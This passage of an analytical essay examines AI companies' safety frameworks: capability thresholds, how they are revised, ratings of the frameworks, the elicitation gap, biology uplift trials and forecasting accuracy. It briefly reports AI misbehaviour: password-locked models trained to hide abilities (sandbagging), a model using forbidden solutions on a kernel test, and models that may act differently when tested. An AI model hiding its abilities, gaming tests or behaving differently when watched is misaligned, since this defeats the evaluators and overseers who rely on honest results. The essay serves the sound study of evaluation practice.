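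Google checks the first point after each post-training run, using facts such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. The second point is explicitly a matter of belief. If the people who accepted the original risk thought danger was remote, they will seldom see an improvement that undermines their reasons, whereas a modest one might if they thought danger was close. Google may run lighter automated tests to confirm that the model is still below its thresholds, but it does not promise to.

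Alert thresholds are supposed to provide the margin. In version 2.0 of Google's framework, from February 2025, they were levels of performance on early-warning tests. They have the same purpose in version 3.1, but Google now says they may also draw on expert assessments and other information. An expert may spot a worrying ability that a fixed score would miss, but may also explain away a worrying score.

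Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but if Google judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may instead include "updating the alert threshold".

Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of about 80 on some test, the alert is set at 60, and a model scores 62. Google's staff investigate, find that many of the questions were easier than intended, and raise the alert to 70, which is the right response to a bad test. If the next model scores 72 and they raise the alert to 77, the margin has shrunk from 20 points to 3 through two decisions that each looked reasonable. Google also reserves the right to lower alerts, or to test more often, when progress is fast enough to make the margin inadequate. Alerts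 can therefore move either way, and the direction will depend on what the staff expect.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework is stricter than its predecessor in one respect, because it adds Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical levels and cover significant but less severe risks from weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. Google therefore starts paying attention to those risks earlier. It also acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

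### How exact the thresholds are

A company that tests on time still has to compare the result with the definition of a threshold. In December 2025, METR compared twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine and a commitment to proper elicitation in only seven. The four best-known companies' wordings for biological and chemical weapons leave much open to interpretation.

| Framework | What the model must be able to do | Baseline for comparison |
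|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and deploy such weapons | None in the definition |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | The same actors without generative AI |
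| Meta, first version | Uniquely enable a threat scenario, such as small unskilled groups completing complex laboratory work | What attackers could do without the model |

These wordings date from late 2025, and some have changed. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that May. The same month, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for legal requirements and described its existing framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework by August.

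None of the four definitions gives a number for how much help is too much. Suppose that in a trial using a harmless stand-in for weapons work, 8% of novices succeed with a search engine and 12% with the model. A worried leader will call that 50% increase "meaningful", while a doubter will say that 88% of novices failed even with the model. The model would be over the line under Karnofsky's suggested threshold of better than one chance in ten, but not under a threshold of double the search-engine success rate. Both thresholds are open to criticism, but with either one the company would have had to decide where to draw the line before it knew the result.

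The choice of baseline affects a threshold more than it may seem to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model with the tools of 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as other companies release better models. Under Meta's wording, a new model is less likely to "uniquely" enable anything as freely available models become more capable, so the threshold can move away as fast as a company approaches it. Meta's approach has some justification, because holding back a model does little good when attackers can download an equally capable one.

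OpenAI and Google accept a similar argument later, when they choose safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection, but OpenAI must announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Google treats the availability of similar models with few safeguards as a sign that its own release adds little risk.

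A company also decides which capabilities get a threshold. OpenAI requires that a risk be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It puts risks that fall short, including nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI, in a research category that has no thresholds. Requiring that a risk be measurable is reasonable, because a threshold that nobody can test for is of little use. But a company that never pays for a test can then truthfully say that the capability does not yet qualify for a threshold.

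Exact wording does not remove the problem either, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but added that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Its new policy that month set the threshold at doubling the pace of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would happen in one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic chose the first meaning.

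The two readings can place the threshold at very different points. If a project spends half its time on researchers' work and half waiting for computers, doubling the researchers' speed makes the whole project only 1.33 times as fast. That would meet a threshold of doubling the researchers' speed but fall well short of doubling the project's speed. Anthropic regarded the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

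Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports, and in November 2026 METR, an outside reviewer, read the evidence somewhat differently from the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

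Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the doubling threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company said it based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the filing, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

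So a forecast set off the trigger. Arguably, a warning should work this way, and Anthropic deserves credit for not waiting. But a company with the same framework text and data would have had nothing to declare if its leaders had expected progress to level off.

### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI has two thresholds for models that speed up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold, which requires tighter security, when it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical threshold is full automation of AI research. If a model crosses it, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

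Either of two signs would show that a model has reached Critical. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does a research scientist's job at a superhuman level. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks). That pace must continue "sustainably for several months".

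Critics argued in 2026 that this comes too late. If "several months" means six, a developer moving at five times the 2024 pace would make 30 months' worth of progress, or six or seven steps the size of the one from o1 to o3, before the lagging indicator requires a halt. If it means three, the developer would make 15 months' worth, or about three steps.

Even this is generous to OpenAI, because it assumes the pace jumps from normal to fivefold overnight and then stays there. If the pace climbed steadily from one to five over the preceding six months, the climb would add another 18 months of progress. And if AI is improving AI, the pace might well keep rising. If it doubles every six months, it goes from fivefold to tenfold while OpenAI waits for confirmation, and those six months contain about 43 months of progress. At that rate of doubling, the pace would have passed Anthropic's twofold threshold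 almost 14 months before OpenAI's lagging indicator was complete.

A fivefold acceleration would also be hard to measure. OpenAI does not define a generation or say how to establish that two steps in progress are equivalent. The rate at which training algorithms improve is one of the better-measured trends, yet the high end of the estimates is about three times the low end. With that much uncertainty, a true fivefold acceleration could be measured as anything from about threefold to about ninefold. A leader who did not want to find it could wait a long time for a measurement clearly above five.

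OpenAI could reply that either of the two signs is enough to trigger the halt, so a superhuman research agent would trigger it without any waiting period. But OpenAI gives no benchmark or method for testing whether an agent is superhuman. Even with such a test, the warning would come late, because the agent would already outdo the best human researchers.

The High threshold is a better answer. OpenAI intends it as the earlier milestone, by which the company will need to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that would be required at Critical. The framework as a whole therefore does not wait for 30 months of progress before anything happens. Its weakness is that it requires only security controls at High. The rest is what OpenAI thinks it will need to have done, and a company that had not done it would be free to continue.

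Waiting also has some merit, because halting development is about the most expensive thing a framework can require, and a single quick release might reflect luck, a burst of hiring or launch timing. A leader who doubts that AI can do research could attribute a twofold speed-up to more chips and staff, but a fivefold speed-up that lasted for months would be very hard to explain away. A later signal will convince more people but leave them less time to act. One proposal tries to avoid this trade-off by relying on an outside measurement. OpenAI would halt development once an independent body found that AI could complete, half of the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. The two-month threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as are OpenAI's factor of five and Anthropic's factor of two, but people who doubt the danger and people who worry about it could both look up the result.

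Doubt about the capability does not seem to be why OpenAI's leaders set a late threshold. The first goal in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, is to build an automated AI researcher. A week later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it was still working out the rules. Such a requirement would apply long before a fivefold acceleration.

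OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, so OpenAI does not have to wait for several months of such attacks before applying it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met this threshold, the company's first Critical designation for any model. OpenAI had warned earlier that Astra might meet it, and had then run more evaluations. A threshold for self-improvement could take the same form if OpenAI described the research tasks that a model would have to complete.

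### What the ratings measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed scores of these frameworks so far. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" earns more than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked all of it for consistency.

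The scores are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic got 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would get 54%.

Scores are lowest for risk analysis, the group of criteria that covers thresholds. The median is 17%, and a company that copied the best text on every criterion would reach only 39%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which is the same problem as with "meaningful" help for novices. Scores are also at or near zero for any commitment to look for kinds of risk that nobody has listed, which leaves the frameworks exposed to capability surprises that take an unexpected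 form.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately used an aspirational standard and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The ranking also calls for some caution. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on more than their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's score applies to the 2025 version of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

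For the doubting developer, the main limitation is that these grades measure documents rather than conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The grades also reflect whether a commitment is present, not its quality, so a company could score well for having a capability threshold that is far too high to catch anything.

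A company that doubts it will ever have to act on its strict promises could score 54% on this scale, mostly by copying existing text. Commitments to testing, audits and independent oversight would cost it money immediately. Companies fall furthest short of the best existing text on governance, where the median score is 20% and copying that text would earn 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance provisions are easier to write than good risk analysis because other industries offer precedents. If so, the immaturity of the science doesn't excuse companies that lack such provisions.

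### Thresholds that people might have written in 2020

Companies wrote all of these frameworks in 2023 or later, when they already had a fair idea of what their models could do. Someone drafting a commitment in 2020 might have promised to stop if an AI system appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done things that look like both. Some people who favour a pause conclude that companies should halt now, as though they had made that promise, at least until safety researchers agree on what safeguards such behaviour calls for and the companies have put them in place.

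The argument is right that a commitment never takes effect if the developer always sets the threshold a little beyond its current models and moves it whenever a model gets close. This can happen without bad faith, because each new model turns out to be less alarming in daily use than it sounded in advance, and the people who work with it adjust their idea of what would be alarming.

But sometimes they are right to adjust. A threshold written in 2020 would have been a guess about which abilities go together with danger, made by people who had never used a system like today's, and some of those guesses were bound to be wrong. For example, a model that deceives a tester in a contrived experiment is concerning, but it may lack the ability or the opportunity to do much harm. People who had made such deception a threshold in 2020 could reasonably have revised it after studying such a model, just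 as a doctor revises the cut-off for a test that turns out to flag healthy patients.

The imaginary commitments also benefit from hindsight. Someone writing them now can pick thresholds that models have crossed and leave out those they haven't, and nobody can check what a company would really have signed. The "then" part of the commitments is even vaguer. A pause that lasts until researchers agree may never end, because researchers disagree about nearly everything in this field. Proponents partly answer this by saying that a developer should stop when a model looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it is definitely dangerous, and should accept some false alarms. That amounts to a rule-out standard with a very low trigger, and a leader who doubts the danger would not have signed it in 2020 either.

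A reader can still check a threshold revision by asking whether the evidence for it would convince someone who never saw the latest score. A study showing that the old test flagged harmless models should meet that standard. If the only new fact is that a model has reached the threshold, the company has learned nothing about where the threshold should be. Google's framework provides for updating alerts after a model sets one off, and whether such an update passes this check depends on what the company writes down. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker between versions without clear justification. Without a change log and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or backing away from its commitment.

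## Experiments on how much a half-hearted test misses

If a company puts little effort into its tests, it can leave its capability threshold unchanged and never find that a model has reached it. Researchers call the difference between what a model shows in a test and what it would show if the testers worked harder the elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't specify how the testers drew them out "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". The audit describes a similar gap in published research, where publication delays and limited access to models can affect results. A leader who cites an academic paper on what models can't do may therefore be relying on a light test of an old model.

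### Early measurements

One of the largest recorded gaps between weak and strong tests of the same model comes from hacking. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker overwrite part of a computer's memory. Another team gave the model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on the first try and all of them when allowed several tries. If the threshold were anywhere between 5% and 71%, the two teams would have disagreed about whether the model had crossed it.

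Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured such improvements by how many times more training computation would have raised the score by the same amount. If a technique lifts a model to the level of one trained with five times the computation, its compute-equivalent gain is 5. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20, while any further training typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks with no further training, although each answer took about ten times as much computation.

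These gains are large compared with Anthropic's fourfold testing interval and sixfold safety margin. A tester who left out step-by-step reasoning could have missed more than the whole margin, at least on tasks where the technique helps. But many of the gains are specific to one kind of task, and Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. Some of the gap has also closed, because leading models now reason step by step without being asked, so even a half-hearted test includes that improvement.

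Studies like these show that more effort raised a score, but not how much ability the testers still missed, because nobody knew the model's true ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding a known ability. They trained fairly small models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and multiple-choice questions.

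A tester using default prompts would have seen only the weaker model. Further training on good worked examples was far more effective. On tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from a weak model worked less well and often left the locked model well short of its true ability, however many it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, for which the company used examples from an earlier Claude.

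They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, only a way to mark answers right or wrong. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model started out so weak that it rarely produced a right answer to reward.

This is mostly good news for a company that wants to find hidden abilities, since a handful of examples is cheap. But in weapons biology, the company would have to pay an expert to write them, and a leader who is sure the model can't help has little reason to do so. Nobody can write examples of abilities that no human has. The hidden abilities in the study may also have been unusually easy to recover, because the researchers had just trained the models on those tasks. In a toy version of the experiment, models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples.

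### What more computing time reveals

By 2026, testers could reveal a good deal just by letting a model work for longer. They limit its working time with a budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with much larger budgets than usual. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it learned whether each answer was right.

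| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain from the larger budget (points) | Average gain from resubmitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
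| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figure is also less reliable than it seems, because it comes from only 12 problems, and 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems.

The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. A company that tested with a smaller budget would miss much more of a model's capability. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

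The gains from resubmitting should be discounted somewhat, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any submitted answer was right. That standard is fair for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but too generous for advice to a novice, who may be unable to tell which of a dozen protocols is correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told whether its answer was right, but only 9 when it was not. So a light test probably misses more in hacking, where a model can check its own work, than in laboratory biology, where it mostly can't.

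AISI's hacking tests fit this pattern. In one set of 71 short exercises, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The Last Ones, a longer AISI exercise, simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

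The gap also shows up in a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI found that one recent model's horizon on the short exercises rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a company whose small tests showed the horizon doubling every five months would have found it doubling about every three months with the larger budget. Tests with too small a budget can therefore appear to confirm a leader's belief that progress is slow.

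Cost is a weak reason to stop a test early. At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 exercises would cost about $3,550 per model. Larger budgets get expensive because each doubling of the tokens adds only about as many points as the last. In tests by the research group Epoch AI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software from scratch. At the price per token of AISI's most expensive attempt, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, which a leading company could still afford.

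Sometimes the extra effort finds nothing, which supports the doubter's view. Every model in the medical benchmark had stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest the gains at high budgets may not hold for all software tasks. A tester can check for this by plotting the score against the budget. If the curve has flattened, a longer run of the same test probably wouldn't raise the score, although better tools still might.

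The date of the test also matters. AISI reported that a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated networks, including one that no model had completed before. A company that tested an early version and kept improving the model could release one noticeably more capable than the one it tested.

### One model on both sides of a line

In one test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the tester's effort alone would decide whether a model crossed a threshold. The model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy arithmetic on an AI chip. Anthropic uses the test to help judge whether a model could automate AI research. It estimates that a human expert would need about one hour to make the kernel 4 times as fast, 8 hours to make it 200 times as fast, and 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast.

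The model's best result with Anthropic's standard scaffold was a 190-fold speed-up, equivalent to a little less than a day of expert work. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427-fold, well above the speed-up equivalent to a full working week.

Suppose a framework required stronger safeguards once a model could do 40 hours' worth of expert work on this test, and two companies reported their results honestly. The company that used the standard scaffold would report 190, which looks comfortably below the threshold of 300, and would add no safeguards. The company that built the better scaffold would report 427 and have to add them.

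Anthropic's formal threshold for this test was 100, not 300, and the model's average score had already passed it, so low effort would not have hidden the result. A low threshold therefore gives some protection against light testing. The better scaffold raised the best score by a factor of about 2.25, so a company allowing for an equally large gap below a danger line of 300 would set its alert threshold at about 133, which the standard result of 190 would have exceeded.

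High scores need checking too. Anthropic found that the model had used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test, though the company did not think such problems changed its overall assessment.

By then most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability were too easy to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more alarming answers. They all either had an easier or different standard in mind or thought less of the model's abilities on reflection. The follow-up was reasonable, since several of the five had given answers that seemed inconsistent. But the company describes no similar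 follow-up with the other eleven, and rechecking only the alarming answers can only make the result less alarming. Anthropic worries about the danger, so if this can happen there, it can surely happen at a company that expects none.

Time limits can also obscure a result. Anthropic ran trials in which experts with doctoral-level training used a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted the critical errors in each protocol, out of a possible 18, with fewer errors indicating a more dangerous model.

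| Model | Days allowed | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |

Opus 4.6 looks less helpful than the model it replaced, but its users had one day less to work. The number of errors tracks the days allowed more closely than the order of release, and Anthropic says the time allowed may explain some of the differences. Anthropic had also lowered its threshold from 4.5 errors to 1.8 after consulting experts, so a model now has to be more helpful to cross it. None of the three groups reached even the old threshold, and nobody knows whether a group with a full week would have.

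### Novices with and without a model

These experiments suggest that light tests make models look safer than they are. Trials with novices give much better evidence to someone who doubts that models have dangerous capabilities, because they show that a model can do very well on a benchmark without helping a person much in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.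 Each person had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with no instructor.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The models helped most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through the procedures before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

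The details also support the doubter's view. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn from a video than from text. Over the weeks, people who had a model became less convinced that it was helping, while those without one became more convinced that it would have helped.

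But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and the tasks proved much harder than that. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Despite eight weeks of laboratory work, it was barely more sensitive to an effect of that size than the light test imagined earlier. Someone who had thought there was a 50% chance that models doubled the odds should lower that estimate to about 40% on learning only that the result was not significant. The slightly lower success rate with models justifies a somewhat larger drop, but it falls far short of establishing that models don't help.

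Results look very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With models, the novices were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone. They also beat experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no model, on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, the study was only partly randomised. Ten participants, who did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternated between working with and without models.

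Both studies used models from about the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. These models made novices about four times as accurate in on-screen tests and perhaps 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task. The two ratios measure different things, but a company that used the first to estimate the second would badly overstate the danger. This gap supports leaders who accept that a model may have a dangerous capability but deny that it would cause harm.

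It doesn't settle the matter for them, because novices may be poor at getting help from a model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them. In the laboratory trial, two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. A more skilled user might have got more help from the same model, although those who used the models most did no better at growing cells. Real attackers would also face problems that the trial removed, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. By December 2026 the models in both studies were more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

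A test with expert users also had mixed results. Anthropic asked 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology to design new biological workflows, some with a Claude model and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders broadly judged no plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Leaders would probably focus on the higher scores if they were already worried about dangerous capabilities, and on the graders' doubts if they were not.

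Extra effort can't solve every problem with these tests. Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

### How much effort a company makes

Researchers chose and recorded the level of effort in these experiments, while in a company it depends on what the leaders will pay for and how soon they want to release the model. AISI can show that a model has a time horizon of 40 minutes on one budget and four hours on another, but not which budget a company would choose if its leaders expected to find nothing. Much of the evidence also comes from organisations that take the danger seriously, such as AISI and Anthropic, so even their standard tests may be more thorough than the best tests of a company that doubts the danger.

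Researchers could test part of this by giving several teams the same password-locked model, telling half the teams that it was probably harmless, and counting how many in each group recovered the hidden ability. None of these studies did so. Even that experiment would show only how hired testers respond to a hint, whereas a real company's testers work for people who believe the model is harmless and want to release it. Until someone examines what such companies have done, we can only guess how sensitive their tests are.

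## Forecasts and surveys: how often expectations were too low

A light test does little harm if the leader who ordered it was right to expect no dangerous capabilities. Evidence can partly settle whether leaders deserve that much trust, because people have published forecasts of AI progress for years and enough of them can now be checked against what happened.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months. Todd has some stake in this conclusion,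 because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype.

His own forecasts were also too low. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel predicted lower scores. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were further off. The median estimate from more than 1,000 of them was that AI would first solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

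Todd gives two reasons for his misses, and a company that doubts it is near a threshold could easily make the same mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale, overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

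The second mistake matters most when scores are low. Suppose a model scores 5% on a test of some dangerous skill, up from 2.6% six months earlier. If the ratio of right to wrong answers keeps doubling every six months, the score will reach 50% in a little over two years, but a leader who extends the two scores in a straight line will expect that to take more than nine years.

An older tournament showed the same tendency. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI beat expectations on three benchmarks and reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these four results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The four results are weaker evidence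 than four independent ones would be, since better language models probably contributed to all of them.

The participants did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions favored this rule because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. Still, a leader who expects AI progress to fall below its trend is claiming to predict better than the rule, which these forecasters failed to do.

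### Virologists and novices

Mathematics benchmarks are only loosely related to weapons. The closest evidence on weapons comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

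Most participants expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. The test covers troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025, before the forecasts were published that July.

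The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. By the experts' own estimates, anyone who used the 0.3% figure because this capability seemed years away was underestimating the risk by a factor of five.

Forecasts of how much the same models would help people in a laboratory erred in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of the eight-week trial with novices that Hong and colleagues reported.

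| Group | Predicted success with the internet alone | Predicted success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Even in a trial of this size, chance can't explain the difference between a forecast of 27% and a result of 5.2%. Some of the error had nothing to do with AI, since the forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do without a model. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

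People who knew the field expected too little of models on a written test and too much of novices who used them. This record is a reason to be suspicious of a low expectation when the safety threshold is a test score, but low expectations have so far been closer to the truth about what an untrained person can accomplish at a lab bench. After seeing the trial's result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat could show these low forecasts to be as wrong as the ones about the virology test.

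### Which forecasts people count

A list of capabilities that arrived early is a biased sample, though it makes a vivid case against doubters. People write about it when a model passes a test years ahead of schedule, but there is usually nothing to report when a capability fails to arrive on time.

Suppose that of 100 forecasts, 30 were too low, 30 were too high and 40 were about right. If people notice 80% of the forecasts that were too low and 20% of those that were too high, they will know of 24 underestimates and 6 overestimates. Underestimates will then make up four-fifths of the errors they know about, although they are only half of all the errors.

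Deadlines add to the bias toward finding forecasts too low, because a forecast that something will happen in 2030 can prove too cautious in 2026 but can't prove too bold until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about thirteen capabilities, most of which the experts expected between 2030 and 2040. By mid-2025, one had arrived and another probably had. The forecasts for the other eleven could not yet be counted as too bold, even if those capabilities eventually arrive late. Todd's scoring has the same problem to a lesser degree, because he scored several end-of-year forecasts in October. These included the one he thought might prove too high, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies.

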